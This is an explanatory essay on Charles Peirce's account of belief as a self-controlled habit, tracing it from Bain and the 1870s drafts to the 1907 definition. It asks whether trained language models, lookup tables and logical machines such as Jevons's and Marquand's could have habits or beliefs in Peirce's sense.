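# Whether machines can have beliefs: Peirce on habit, disposition and self-control

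## What did Peirce mean by calling belief a habit?

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was an American logician, mathematician and scientist who worked for many years as an assistant at the United States Coast Survey. He founded pragmatism, the school of philosophy that explains what an idea means by the difference it could make to how someone acts.

In 1907 Peirce defined a belief as a deliberate, or self-controlled, habit. On this account, someone who believes that the ice is thin is ready to keep off it if they want to stay dry, and can examine and change that readiness. The definition does not mention a brain, a soul or a feeling of conviction, so we can ask whether a machine has beliefs by asking whether it has habits and controls them. Peirce took some thirty-five years to arrive at this wording, adding its parts at different times.

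### Bain and the Metaphysical Club

Many earlier philosophers took belief to be a kind of feeling. David Hume described it as an idea with a particular vividness, and Walter Bagehot still wrote of an "emotion of conviction" in the 1870s. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, contrasts these views with that of the psychologist Alexander Bain, who tied belief to the will and to bodily movement. Bain wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". If he was right, we find out whether someone believes a bridge is safe by seeing whether he will walk on it, however strong or weak his conviction feels to him.

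Peirce came across the idea in the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group that met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the early 1870s. Its members included William James and the future Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Another member, the lawyer Nicholas St. John Green, often urged the others to apply Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". In 1907, Peirce called pragmatism "scarce more than a corollary" of this definition.

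Peirce's own first attempts to explain this are in drafts from 1872 and 1873. He wrote in *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"* that when we believe a proposition, it determines our actions according to some rule, so that anyone who knew the belief could work out the behaviour. We may have the same proposition in mind when we doubt it, but we do not act from it. There are degrees between belief and doubt. A man who is sure that an insurance company will pay gives the full price for a policy, while one who suspects that it may default offers less. In *Chap. 5th*, a draft of March 1873, Peirce compared belief with knowing French. Someone who knows French need not have any French word in mind at the moment, but the right word comes when he thinks of the object.

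### Doubt, belief and the meaning of an idea

Peirce published the theory in two magazine essays. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he granted that doubting and believing feel different, but he put more weight on a practical difference. Belief leaves us in a condition in which "we shall behave in a certain way, when the occasion arises", though it does not make us act at once. His example was the Assassins, the followers of the Old Man of the Mountain, who rushed to their deaths at his command because they believed that obedience would win them everlasting happiness. If they had doubted it, they would not have done so. Peirce treated the feeling of believing as a more or less sure sign that such a habit exists, not as the belief itself.

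For Peirce, doubt is an uneasy state that a person struggles to leave, and he called this struggle inquiry. Doubt starts when habit fails to settle what to do. In the 1878 essay, a passenger on a horse-drawn tram opens his purse, finds a nickel and five coppers, and hesitates over which to pay with. A passenger who already had a habit of paying one way would not hesitate. By 1905, in a passage that Engel quotes, Peirce described doubt more precisely as "the privation of a habit" rather than a rival habit, a spell of erratic activity that lasts until some habit takes over. So nobody can doubt just by deciding to. Turning a sentence into a question leaves the old habit unchanged, which is why Peirce insisted that inquiry needs "a real and living doubt".

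In 1877 Peirce still set a low standard for belief. He compared it to the association in the nervous system that makes the mouth water at the smell of a peach. That response is involuntary, so the comparison doesn't require a believer to deliberate.

A year later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce turned his account of belief into an account of meaning. He argued that the only function of thought is to produce belief, and that the essence of a belief is a habit. So two people whose habits would lead them to act alike in every possible situation hold the same belief, even if one asserts a sentence that the other denies. The meaning of a thought is therefore the habits it involves. A habit depends on when and how it leads us to act. Perception prompts the act, and the purpose of the act is always some result that we can perceive. From this he drew the rule now known as the pragmatic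 maxim, that our whole conception of an object is our conception of the effects we take it to have that could conceivably bear on practice. When we call a thing hard, for instance, we mean that many other substances will not scratch it.

Peirce knew that the argument depends on its premise about belief. In lectures of 1903, he recalled that he had rested the maxim on the premise that belief is mainly a deliberate preparedness to act, and then asked how we know that belief is nothing but that. Schmidt (2020) excerpts these lectures in *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism*, among 61 formulations of the maxim.

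In manuscripts of 1907, Peirce tried another argument, which Hookway (2011) reconstructs in *The Pragmatic Maxim and the Proof of Pragmatism (3)*. Every sign has an interpretant, the effect it produces in whoever interprets it. The interpretant of a concept may be another concept, as when someone explains "bachelor" as "unmarried man", but the second concept then needs an interpretant of its own. The series can end only in something that is general, as concepts are, but is not another sign. Peirce proposed that this was a change of habit. Hookway finds the proof incomplete. Peirce listed conceptions, desires, expectations and habits as the options without showing that there are no others. He also never ruled out that the final habit might be one of inference alone, with no connection to action, a possibility that matters for anything that reasons fluently but does little else.

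### Action, circumstances and motive

The manuscripts of 1907 also give the claim its general form. To describe a habit, Peirce wrote in a passage that Schmidt reprints, one must describe the kind of action it leads to, "with the specification of the conditions and of the motive". Set out in letters:

*A person who believes p would act in way A, in circumstances C, given motive M.*

Each letter is needed. Most people who believe that a river is full of crocodiles stay out of the water, while a crocodile hunter with the same belief heads towards it, because they differ in M. For the same reason, a single act never identifies a belief by itself. A man who walks straight across a field may believe that this is the quickest way home, or he may like the view from the middle.

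In a 1904 definition that Engel quotes, Peirce describes belief in a proposition as a "controlled and contented habit" of acting in ways that will bring about desired results only if the proposition is true. For example, a man hurrying home may walk straight across a field because he believes that path is the shortest, but it will get him home soonest only if he is right.

The straight line is one of two examples that Peirce attached to a definition of belief in 1895, and Hookway gives both. Peirce described belief as a habit-like state of mind that the believer knows he is in. When the right occasion came, it would make a difference to what he did, provided that he was acting deliberately. In the first example, p is the proposition that a straight line is the shortest distance between two points. The motive is a wish to take the shortest route, the circumstances (C) are that the person thinks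 he can travel in a straight line, and the action is that he does so. C therefore contains a second belief. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a ditch in the way will go round, even though he still believes p. Peirce's formula therefore cannot translate beliefs one at a time into bare movements, and Engel argues that Peirce never meant it to, because a belief gets its identity partly from its inferential links with other beliefs.

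In the second, harder example, a man drinks alcohol even though he believes it is harmful and does not want to injure himself. Without the words about deliberation, the definition would wrongly predict that he does not drink. One would have to conclude that he does not really believe alcohol is harmful, or that he does not mind the harm, and neither need be true. Peirce's answer was that a man who drinks "for the sake of the momentary satisfaction" is not acting deliberately. The habit that makes up his belief concerns what he would do if he were acting deliberately, so his drinking does not count against his having that belief.

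This repair would make the definition empty if "he was not acting deliberately" could excuse any conduct, because no behaviour would then count against a belief. The phrase therefore needs a meaning that does not depend on whether the person acted as he believes. Peirce began to supply one in 1906, in a passage that Schmidt includes, where he explained conduct as voluntary action under the control of "adequate deliberation". For the drinker, this suggests looking at what he does when he has time to think and is not drinking, such as what he buys for the week, what he advises his son to do, and whether he takes steps after a bad evening to prevent another. If his supposed belief makes no difference on those occasions either, there is no good reason to credit him with it.

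The example also shows that a "habit" in Peirce's sense is very different from a drug addict's "habit", which overrides deliberation. Hookway stresses that a Peircean habit can run automatically and still be open to its owner's inspection and correction. When he was being strict, Peirce used the word only for tendencies built up by repetition, not for dispositions such as the solubility of salt.

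### Why a would-be is not a list of actions

Both the 1895 definition and the general form set out in letters above depend on the word "would". Peirce used "would-be" as a noun for a real general tendency, and in 1907 he wrote that such a tendency always means more than any "agglomeration of actual happenings".

Peirce wrote in 1878 that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any circumstances that could possibly occur, "no matter how improbable they may be". Two shop assistants, for example, might have given correct change to every customer for ten years without anyone ever overpaying. If one would call back a customer who overpaid and the other would pocket the money, they have different habits despite their identical records. In 1902 Peirce gave the reason, in words that Engel quotes: every habit has, or is, a general law, whereas the past contains only "a certain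 collection" of cases. A law also covers cases that have not come up, including those that never will.

Peirce had not always been so firm. In his 1878 essay, he imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses on it. He wrote that it would not be false to say that all hard bodies stay soft until something touches them, only an unusual way of speaking. If that were right, there would also be no fact about what the second shop assistant would have done with the extra coin. By 1905 Peirce held that possibility is "sometimes of a real kind", as Schmidt's collection records, and on that view the diamond was hard all along. His theory of belief requires the later position, because a person can believe for a lifetime that a certain mushroom is deadly and never come across one.

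It follows that nobody can identify a belief from a record of behaviour alone, however long. To attribute a belief is to propose a hypothesis about a law, and we test it like other such hypotheses, by predicting what will happen in new cases and checking. The pragmatic maxim applies here to belief itself. The meaning of an intellectual concept is general, so it could be a habit, which is also general, but not a finite set of acts. Peirce objected for the same reason when James explained meaning partly through "experiences to be expected", because each experience is a single event and no number of single events adds up to a general idea.

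### Unconscious, or a habit one is aware of?

Peirce's statements about whether we are aware of our beliefs are in tension. The 1878 essay gives awareness as the first property of belief, and the 1895 definition includes it too. His 1893 revision of *The Fixation of Belief* calls belief "something more than a habit", partly because "we know pretty nearly what we believe". Yet in 1905 he described belief as a habit of mind that is "mostly (at least) unconscious".

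Part of the conflict is only apparent. The 1905 sentence denies that belief is "a momentary mode of consciousness", and the comparison with French shows how we can still be aware of our beliefs. A woman who knows French is aware that she knows it, in the sense that she can say so if asked, even though she goes most of the day without thinking of French. If "mostly unconscious" means "unconscious most of the time", the two statements agree here. They still disagree about a man who learns only from his own flinching that he considers the neighbour's dog dangerous. The 1895 wording implies that he had no such belief before he noticed, while the 1905 wording allows that he did.

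Peirce's 1907 definition of belief replaces awareness with deliberateness, or self-control. Whether self-control itself requires consciousness is a separate question. Peirce held that an inquirer is "under a compulsion to believe just what he does believe", and that experience changes his beliefs in ways he cannot resist, so "deliberate" cannot mean that people choose their beliefs. Engel locates the control in what the inquirer does about a belief once he recognises that it ought to depend on evidence. The inquirer can then call it into doubt, suspend it or stand by it.

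People also hold many common-sense beliefs that hardly anyone has ever examined. In *Critical Reflection and Common-Sense Beliefs*, Poggiani argues that Peirce's reliance on common sense is compatible with his demand that we explain propositions through self-controlled conduct, although the two seem to conflict. The simplest way to allow for unexamined beliefs is to read "self-controlled" as a capacity. The holder must be able to examine and change the habit, whether or not the occasion has arisen.

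### How a trained network works

The machines to which people now most often attribute beliefs are language models, a kind of neural network. A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A program cuts the input text into small pieces and turns these into numbers. The network then multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to calculate a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again, producing the answer piece by piece. The weights start out random, and training sets them. The training program compares the network's prediction with the piece that actually came next, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Further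 rounds strengthen the kinds of answer or action that people or automatic checks score highly. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context, which is the text given to the model as input, changes from moment to moment. It consists of instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and whatever the model has just written. One sentence in the context can change an answer completely, but it doesn't change the weights, and its influence ends once it drops out of the context, unless a program has stored it and puts it back.

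## What separates a habit from a mere disposition?

Training leaves a network with lasting tendencies to answer in certain ways. Salt has a lasting tendency to dissolve in water, but in everyday speech nobody calls that a habit. If a belief is a self-controlled habit, we need to know which tendencies count as habits and whether it matters how they were acquired. In 1907, the year he defined belief, Peirce restricted the word "habit" to tendencies that come from practice. At other times he used it broadly enough to include salt's tendency to dissolve.

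### The 1907 passage

Hookway quotes the passage in which Peirce distinguished habits from dispositions by their origin. Peirce thought everyone knows, even if they could not put it into words, that someone who behaves the same way many times in similar circumstances comes to have a tendency to behave that way when such circumstances return. He called a tendency acquired this way a habit, and one with some other origin a mere disposition.

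A woman who moves from London to Paris has to look left instead of right before stepping off the kerb, because the nearest traffic now comes from the left. At first she reminds herself, but after some weeks she looks left without thinking, even on streets she has never seen before. Unlike this habit, her tendency to blink when an insect flies at her eye did not come from practice, so in the strict sense it is only a disposition.

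Peirce counted imaginings as well as perceptions among the circumstances that trigger a habit. A woman who habitually looks left before crossing a road does so when she sees the road and imagines crossing it. If she is standing at the kerb waiting for a friend, she sees the same road but isn't thinking of crossing, so the habit isn't triggered.

Peirce stressed that people have some control over themselves because they can control their habits. A woman who knows that repeatedly crossing streets will change how she crosses them can choose to practise on quiet ones. Peirce thought that repetition in imagination would work too. The woman cannot control her blinking this way. The origin of a habit therefore matters to Peirce because more practice can usually alter a tendency that came from practice.

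Peirce did not think the number of repetitions was decisive. In 1898 he wrote that "mere slothful repetition" plays only a supporting part in forming most habits, which generally take effort. In the 1870s the French philosopher Léon Dumont argued that the first act must already leave some trace, because if it changed nothing, a thousand repetitions would change nothing either. Training a neural network meets Dumont's condition, since each correction shifts the weights a little.

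The reference-work entry *Habit* defines a habit roughly as an acquired propensity or disposition to act regularly in familiar circumstances. Morelli, in *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy*, objects that people often equate habits with dispositions because they assume habits are acquired dispositions, without examining how the two are related. Ramsey was a British philosopher who had read Peirce and also connected belief with action.

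One of Dumont's examples shows why the short definition is too broad. A garment clings to the body better after someone has worn it for a time than it did when new. William James repeated the example in his chapter on habit, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, and took such cases to show that habit is at bottom physical. He argued that living things form habits because their tissue is plastic, meaning that an influence can reshape it and it then keeps the new shape. The fit of an old coat is an acquired disposition produced by repetition. But the coat did not practise anything, because its wearer did the moving, and it has no perceptions or imaginings to make up the circumstances that Peirce described.

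A network falls somewhere between the coat and the woman. In the first stage of training, the program strengthens the response that matches the text that actually came next, which is often not what the network predicted. This looks unlike practice, in which a person repeats the act that becomes habitual. The difference shrinks as training goes on, because the network more often gives the right response itself, and the program strengthens it. It shrinks further in the later rounds, when the network produces whole answers and the program reinforces those that score well. A child who learns to spell from a teacher's corrections goes through something similar, and we readily say that she acquires a habit.

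### Why meaning has to end in a habit

Peirce distinguished habits from mere dispositions while arguing in 1907 that the interpretants of a concept must end in a habit or a change of habit. The argument relies on the fact that some signs have effects that are not themselves signs. In the first version of the 1907 article, Peirce gave the example of an infantry officer who shouts "Ground arms!" The order has had its full effect once the musket butts slam down, because nobody needs to interpret the slam.

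An order of this kind has a single event as its result, but the meaning of a concept is general. The effect that Peirce was looking for, which he called the ultimate logical interpretant, therefore had to be general too. Conceptions would not do, because they would explain concepts by means of more concepts. He considered three other candidates:

- *Desires.* A desire for fruit is general only because it contains the concept of fruit, so the same difficulty returns.
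- *Expectations.* An expectation of rain likewise gets its generality from the concept of rain.
- *Habits.* A habit is general in its own right, because it covers every occasion of a certain kind, and it can guide conduct without anyone interpreting it.

Peirce illustrates this with irrational numbers, such as the square root of two, which no fraction equals exactly. Someone who grasps this stops searching for the exact fraction and looks for one that is close enough for the purpose. They may also be able to recite the definition, but their understanding ultimately consists in this way of proceeding.

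Hookway supports the idea by comparing two ways to show that we understand a word: defining it and using it properly. A definition is weaker evidence, because a person can parrot the definition of "complex number" without understanding it, and may even think they understand it. If they use the concept successfully in their reasoning, no such doubt remains.

In one version of his account, Peirce described a sign's final effect as a habit-change, "a modification of a person's tendencies toward action". Salt is disposed to react to water, but no sign changes how it will react next time, so a mere disposition like this would not serve his purpose. If learning a concept is a change in one's tendencies, only something whose tendencies can change in response to signs can learn one.

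Hookway complains that Peirce's list of candidates may be incomplete. Peirce's drafts strengthen the complaint, because the first version mentions only concepts, desires and habits, and expectations appear later. Hookway also thinks Peirce dismissed conceptions too quickly. We do learn something when we explain "bachelor" through "unmarried", and the charge of circularity applies only if the aim is to explain what it is for anything to be a concept. Peirce admitted that he had "only a strong impression", after a lifetime of study, that all signs of the relevant kind are general or closely connected with something general.

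Hookway also objects that Peirce did not connect meaning to action, and showed at most that the meaning of a concept takes the form "if this were to happen, that would follow". Many statements of this form guide nobody's conduct, such as one about what would happen to the dust of an exploding star that no one will ever observe. John Fitzgerald tried to make the connection by appealing to the purpose of the person who uses the sign, but Hookway finds little in the manuscripts to support this.

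Whether the final habit can be one of inference alone matters a great deal for machines. Suppose that a program draws all the right conclusions from "the bridge is unsafe" but controls no vehicle and advises no one. If a habit of inference is enough, the program could fully grasp the concept "unsafe". If a habit of action is required, it could not, at least until someone connected it to something it could steer. The 1907 argument gives a reason to look for tendencies that signs can change, but it does not settle whether these must be tendencies to act or whether tendencies to infer are enough.

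### Crystals, instincts and laws of nature

For most of his career Peirce used "habit" more loosely. Stjernfelt (2016), in *Dicisigns and habits*, calls his notion "famously wide" because it also includes natural dispositions. As early as 1877 Peirce wrote that the habit of mind that leads us from premises to a conclusion may be "constitutional or acquired". In 1902 he described a wider sense of the word, which applies to a man, an animal, a vine or a crystal-forming chemical if it tends to behave in a way we can describe in general terms.

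Peirce knew that his use of "habit" stretched the word. Also in 1902, he called an instinct an inherited habit, but immediately added that "inherited disposition" would be more accurate. By 1905 he saw no advantage in a separate name for inborn tendencies. In 1907 he drew the strict distinction between habit and disposition, but he set it aside within two years. In a manuscript dated 18 November 1908, available on the transcription site FromThePage, he first gave the ordinary meaning of "habit", which requires that a person has behaved many times in one general way under one general kind of circumstances and, as a result, tends to go on doing so. He then explained that his own use disregards both how the habit arose and the difference between a person's behaviour and a thing's.

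In 1913 he put the wide sense into a formula:

*B has a habit if, in circumstances of kind A, B would tend to be C.*

Suppose B is a grain of salt, A is contact with water, and C is being dissolved. The salt then has a habit, because every real would-be is a habit under this definition.

Peirce stretched the word "habit" so far because he believed that the universe began in chaos, without any regularity, and that the laws of nature developed out of it as habits do. He explained this in an 1891 letter to his former student Christine Ladd-Franklin, which Semioticon's *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023) quotes at length. In his account, things had by chance slight tendencies to follow rules they had followed before, and acting on such a tendency strengthened it. There were also slight tendencies to do something different from before, but these undermined themselves, since acting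 on one meant departing from past behaviour, including past departures. The tendency to form habits grew by the same process, so the universe acquired a habit of taking habits.

In Peirce's cosmology, habits are more or less open to change, and the capacity to form new habits is itself a kind of habit. He supposed in the same letter that matter is "merely mind deadened by the development of habit". He thought law would completely overcome spontaneity only in the infinite future, and he called that state death. In a 1906 draft letter that Semioticon also quotes, he told the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller that the laws of nature are presumably not absolutely rigid even now. One can accept Peirce's account of belief without accepting any of this as physics, but the cosmology still shows how he thought of habit.

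The choice between the two senses of "habit" affects which machines could have beliefs. In the wide sense, almost every working machine has habits. A thermostat has one because it would switch on the heating if the room cooled. The habit requirement in Peirce's definition of belief then excludes hardly anything, so whether a machine has beliefs depends almost entirely on whether its habits are self-controlled. In the strict sense, a machine whose maker built in all of its responses has no habits and so no beliefs, however well it behaves. Some philosophers would reject that result because they think the right dispositions are enough for belief, whatever their origin.

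The strict reading also implies, oddly, that a person's inborn tendency to infer fire from smoke could never become a belief, even if they could later examine and correct it, because they did not learn it. Peirce's use of "habit" over the decades favours the wide sense, and his 1907 distinction appears where he explains how people control themselves. His stress on acquisition therefore seems better read as part of his account of control than as a separate test that every belief must pass.

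### A lookup table, a network and its copy

Suppose an office needs a device that gives the day of the week for any date in 2027. A clerk writes a table with 365 lines, and a simple program looks up the right line. A programmer trains a small network on the same 365 dates, correcting it repeatedly until it gets every one right. She then copies its weights onto a second computer that runs the same software. All three devices give "Friday" for 1 January 2027, and they give the same day as each other for every other date in the year.

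In the wide sense, each device has a habit, since each would give certain answers to certain questions. The strict sense requires practice, so the table has no habit in that sense, because the clerk wrote each line once, before the device had answered anything. The trained network plausibly does have one, if repeated correction counts as practice.

A copy of a trained model is harder to classify than the original. It has the same weights, but no one has corrected it, and it acquired its tendencies all at once. Peirce's remark about instinct suggests one answer. If an inherited habit is more accurately called an "inherited disposition", then the copy has only a disposition, however much practice shaped the original.

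Moving a network raises a problem for this answer. To move it, a programmer copies its weights to a second computer and then deletes them from the first. Hardly anyone would say that the network loses its habits this way, any more than a pianist loses hers by moving house. But moving differs from copying only in the final deletion. If a moved network keeps its habits and a copy has none, then whether the network on the second computer has habits depends on whether someone deleted the weights from the first.

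Peirce's own maxim supports the same conclusion. The copy and the original would respond alike in every possible situation, even after further training, if both received the same training. No conceivable effect on their behavior could therefore tell us which one has a habit and which does not. Once the programmer corrects them differently, they will begin to respond differently, and each will then have practice of its own.

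A defender of the strict sense can reply that history is part of the meaning of some words. A birthmark that looks exactly like a scar is not a scar, because no wound caused it. "Habit" may be such a word, but that would only settle how to use the word. It would not show that the copy lacks anything that matters for belief. On Peirce's account, a belief is a readiness to act that its holder can examine and change, and both parts of that description concern what the holder would do, not where the readiness came from.

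The table and the network give identical answers for 2027, but they differ in what they would do with other dates. The table has no entry for 1 January 2028, whereas the network calculates its answers from the numbers in the date, so it would return something. If it returns "Saturday", and also gets most other dates in 2028 right, training has given it something like a general rule. If its answers are no better than guesses, it has probably learned 365 separate responses, which makes it more like the table than it first seemed.

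The network and the table also differ in how they change. Suppose the office decides to abbreviate the days, writing "Fri" instead of "Friday". If the programmer corrects the network on a few dozen dates, the change will usually spread to other dates. The clerk has to alter every line of the table or write a program to do it. Using the table, even for years, gives it no new tendency.

In ordinary cases, a history of practice is good evidence that a thing can go on learning. It is not conclusive, because either can exist without the other. If the programmer removed the training program and left the network running, the network would still have its history of practice but could learn nothing more. Or an engineer might work out suitable weights on paper, type them into a network and leave the training program switched on. That network would have no history of practice, yet it could learn as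 readily as the first could before its training program was removed.

Of these two, the network without a training program has the better claim to the word "habit". Something can keep a habit after losing the capacity to form others, as an old pianist does when she can no longer learn new pieces but still plays the ones she knows. The engineer's network has the better claim to belief, because Peirce's definition requires that the holder be able to change the habit. A network that can no longer learn is closer to matter as Peirce's cosmology describes it, with tendencies that have become too fixed to change. Language models are normally in this condition while people use them, although their developers can train them again.

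Even the engineer's network has only part of what Peirce asked for. It can change, but so far only when someone else decides it should. The clerk's office wanted abbreviations, and the programmer chose the dates and made the corrections. The woman in Paris, by contrast, noticed for herself that she was looking the wrong way and decided to practise.

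## What did Peirce think machines could and could not do?

Peirce knew of two machines that drew conclusions from premises, and he returned to the subject of machines for some twenty years. He thought these machines reasoned, in one sense of the word. But he found that a person had to decide what they should work on and check whether they were working well, a limitation similar to that of the office's network.

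### Two machines that drew conclusions

Peirce's *Logical Machines*, which appeared in the *American Journal of Psychology* in 1887, compares two logical machines. The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons built the first in 1869 and showed it to the Royal Society the next year. It looked like a very small upright piano, and people called it the "logical piano". Allan Marquand, who had studied under Peirce at Johns Hopkins University, designed the second in 1881 and built an improved model a year later. Amini (2008) tells the history of both machines in an article also called *Logical Machines*.

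Both machines started from every possible combination of a few terms and removed those that the premises ruled out. Suppose the premises are that all robins are birds and all birds have feathers. Let A stand for "robin", B for "bird" and C for "feathered", and let a small letter stand for the opposite, so that b means "not a bird". These three terms give eight combinations.

| Combination | What it describes | What happens to it |
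|---|---|---|
| ABC | a robin that is a bird and has feathers | stays |
| ABc | a robin that is a bird and has no feathers | the second premise removes it |
| AbC | a robin that is not a bird and has feathers | the first premise removes it |
| Abc | a robin that is not a bird and has no feathers | the first premise removes it |
| aBC | some other bird, with feathers | stays |
| aBc | some other bird, without feathers | the second premise removes it |
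| abC | a feathered thing that is neither robin nor bird | stays |
| abc | anything else | stays |

Only one of the remaining combinations contains A, and it also contains C. So all robins have feathers.

The operator of Marquand's machine enters the first premise in the form "not a robin, or a bird" by pressing the keys for a and B together and then pulling a cord. She enters the second premise the same way, with the keys for b and C. Pressing the keys only formulates a statement, and pulling the cord puts it into effect. Peirce called this good logic, because philosophers tend to forget there is a cord to pull. Jevons's machine needed ten movements for the same syllogism. Both machines had room for four terms, which give sixteen combinations, so each line of the table would appear twice, once with D and once with d.

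The operator had to find the conclusion, "all robins have feathers", among the remaining combinations, because neither machine displayed those words or anything equivalent. Peirce thought that doing this with Jevons's machine was harder than working out the syllogism unaided. The philosopher F. H. Bradley, whom Amini quotes, denied that the machine made inferences at all, because reading the conclusion "is to some extent making it".

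Peirce accepted this but considered it a fault that a better design could fix. He proposed adding display faces that would each leave out certain letters. A face without B would reduce the table above to AC, aC and ac, and a reader could see that Ac, the featherless robin, was missing. Someone would still have to read the face, but someone also has to read what a human logician writes down, and we don't conclude that the logician inferred nothing.

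### Why a yacht is a reasoning machine

Peirce thought all reasoning machines work on a simple principle. Reasoning depends on some relation among the things we reason about, and a machine can reason about them if its builder can set up the same relation among its parts. To infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C", we need a machine in which event A forces event B and event B forces event C. Event A then forces event C without the builder having to connect them directly.

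Peirce concluded that every machine is a reasoning machine, because the relations its builder puts in bring about others that nobody expressly intended. If an engineer meshes one gear with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third must turn in the same direction, although she did not join those two directly. Peirce also counted the chemist's flasks as instruments of thought, though their results depend on the laws of nature. He thought people do substantially the same thing when they reason without help, since they construct an image under certain general conditions and observe what comes of it.

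In a 1906 manuscript, Peirce went further and wrote that the feeblest logical machines are the ones expressly designed to do logic. A fast yacht, for example, solves problems in hydrodynamics far beyond the mathematics of the age. No one in 1906 could calculate exactly how water would flow around a hull at speed, but anyone could launch the yacht and time it.

Amini sees a problem here about where to draw the line, and cites an example from the philosopher John Searle. Searle asked whether a nail computes how far to travel into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, and thought it absurd to say it does. Peirce could have accepted that the nail computes, because he wanted to draw attention to reason throughout the material universe. In 1902 he wrote that a logical machine reasons no more than any other machine does, and differs only in applying a very simple principle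 in a complicated way.

This use of "reasoning" is as broad as the sense of "habit" that covers salt. It is consistent, but it doesn't help us decide what has beliefs, because it also covers a yacht, and nobody supposes that a yacht believes anything about water. We need to know what Peirce thought the machines lacked to decide that.

### Two limits and a loom

In 1887, Peirce named two "inherent impotencies" of every machine. The first is that it has no originality or initiative. It cannot find its own problems or choose between different possible procedures. His example was a theorem about ten straight lines in a plane, which the German mathematician Karl von Staudt had proved from a few premises. Each step of the proof is simple, but there are 70 or 80 of them, and Peirce asked how a machine could find its way through them. Even if it could, he added, it would still do only the specific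 kind of thing its designer had planned.

Peirce didn't consider a machine's lack of originality a defect, because we want it to do our business rather than its own. He thought balloons were difficult to use because they had too much initiative. He joked that we no more want an original machine than an American board of college trustees would hire an original professor.

The second limit is that a machine's design fixes its capacity. Jevons's machine could handle four letters, and Peirce thought that adding more would make it intolerably complicated. Every added letter doubles the number of combinations, so six letters give 64 and ten give 1,024. The unaided mind has limits too, but Peirce thought that a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper could pass tomorrow whatever limit it had today. This is partly because algebra lets us name a whole expression. We can write t for a + b, so that (a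 + b)c = d becomes tc = d, and then use t in further expressions, however complicated.

At the end of the article Peirce suggested a way past part of the first limit. He saw no great difficulty in building a machine for the logic of relations, which deals with statements such as "everyone trusts someone" and allows the same premises to be combined in many different ways. The first such machine would be like a hand-loom with many shuttles, because the operator would have to choose which premises to combine at each step. Peirce proposed studying how to get from there to a counterpart of the Jacquard loom, which takes its pattern from punched cards, so that the weaver need not choose each thread. He was in effect asking for a program, and as Amini points out, the English mathematician Charles Babbage had already adapted the loom's cards for arithmetic in his design for an "analytical engine",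 which he never built. In a letter to Marquand dated 30 December 1886, Peirce also recommended electricity for really complicated problems and described circuits for the logical operations "and" and "or" (Legris and Olezza, *Mechanisms, Deduction, and Semiosis*, 2024).

Amini thinks that neither limit applies to a universal machine, which can do what any other computing machine does if it receives a description of that machine as its program. Such a machine isn't confined to one kind of task, and only its storage limits its capacity, just as the supply of paper limits a person working with a pencil. This is a convincing case against the second limit, but Amini's case against the first, the lack of originality, is weaker, as he partly recognises. Alan Turing argued that a universal machine must have originality if any machine has it, but Amini notes that this leaves open whether any machine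 does. A Jacquard loom, for example, can weave any pattern punched into its cards without having designed any of them.

### Steps that the premises do not contain

In *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript known as MS 831, Peirce disagreed with the logic books of his day, which taught that a given set of premises has one conclusion, or very few. He pointed out that mathematicians had deduced all of higher arithmetic, with its hundreds of theorems, from six assumptions about number. Anyone who reasons from premises with so many conclusions has to choose which ones are worth drawing and work out how to reach them.

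Some proofs use things that the premises never mention. In the same manuscript, Peirce works out the sum of the internal angles of a pentagon. Two diagonals drawn from one corner divide the figure into three triangles. The angles of each triangle add up to two right angles, so those of the pentagon add up to six right angles. The proof depends on someone thinking to draw the diagonals, which appear in neither the problem nor the answer.

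Peirce elsewhere called reasoning of this kind theorematic. It requires an ingenious experiment on the diagram, which introduces an idea foreign to the premises. He contrasted it with corollarial reasoning, in which we represent the premises and read the conclusion off the diagram as it stands, as with the robins. Legris and Olezza hold that, for Peirce, machines fail because they can do only corollarial reasoning. They cite his 1894 remark that the higher forms of deduction require an act of living choice beyond the power of any conceivable machine. They also report that the Peirce scholar Kenneth Ketner proposed reserving the name "Peirce machine" for one that could reason theorematically. A machine would not qualify just by making random choices, because the choice has to serve the proof.

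Peirce was not consistent about this. In *Reasoning and Instinct* he wrote that it was "a mere question of expense" to construct a machine that would produce every known theorem of arithmetic and advance the science faster than mathematicians were doing. This manuscript was probably written after the 1894 text, because it calls its example of a mortal man "Aquinaldo", apparently after Emilio Aguinaldo, the Filipino leader who became famous in the United States in 1898. If it was later, Peirce had by then either given up his 1894 claim or come to think that a machine could reach theorems without living choice.

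Later mathematics supports both remarks up to a point. Peirce wrote in 1883 that the algebra of relations cannot be subjected to "hard and fast rules", and Amini reads this as an early glimpse of a theorem that Alonzo Church proved in 1936. Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in the logic of relations, whether it is a theorem. A machine can still go through all possible proofs one by one, and it will eventually find a proof of any statement that is a theorem. If the statement is not a theorem, the search may never end. So Peirce was right that no rule settles every case, but this doesn't show that people have some other faculty that does, or that a mechanism cannot produce a choice that follows no rule of logic. William Rapaport makes a similar point in a reply to the philosopher James Fetzer, which Legris and Olezza report. He says that a procedure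 might produce a dream even though a dream is not itself a procedure for solving anything.

### Valid conclusions without a mind

Amini thinks the machines mattered to Peirce for a different reason. They gave him an argument against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people think. Peirce had opposed this view since 1865, and one of his early arguments concerned an ancient tablet in a language nobody can now read. If the tablet contains a valid argument, it did not stop being valid when its last reader died. The machines were existing examples of valid reasoning with apparently no mind behind it. In 1902 Peirce wrote that they have "no souls that we know of", and that if we found out that they did think, this would have no bearing on whether their operations were logically correct, which we would check just as we do now.

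He applied the same test to people. We can regard a man as a machine that turns a written premise into a written conclusion, and whether the conclusion is right doesn't depend on whether gears or brain cells produced it.

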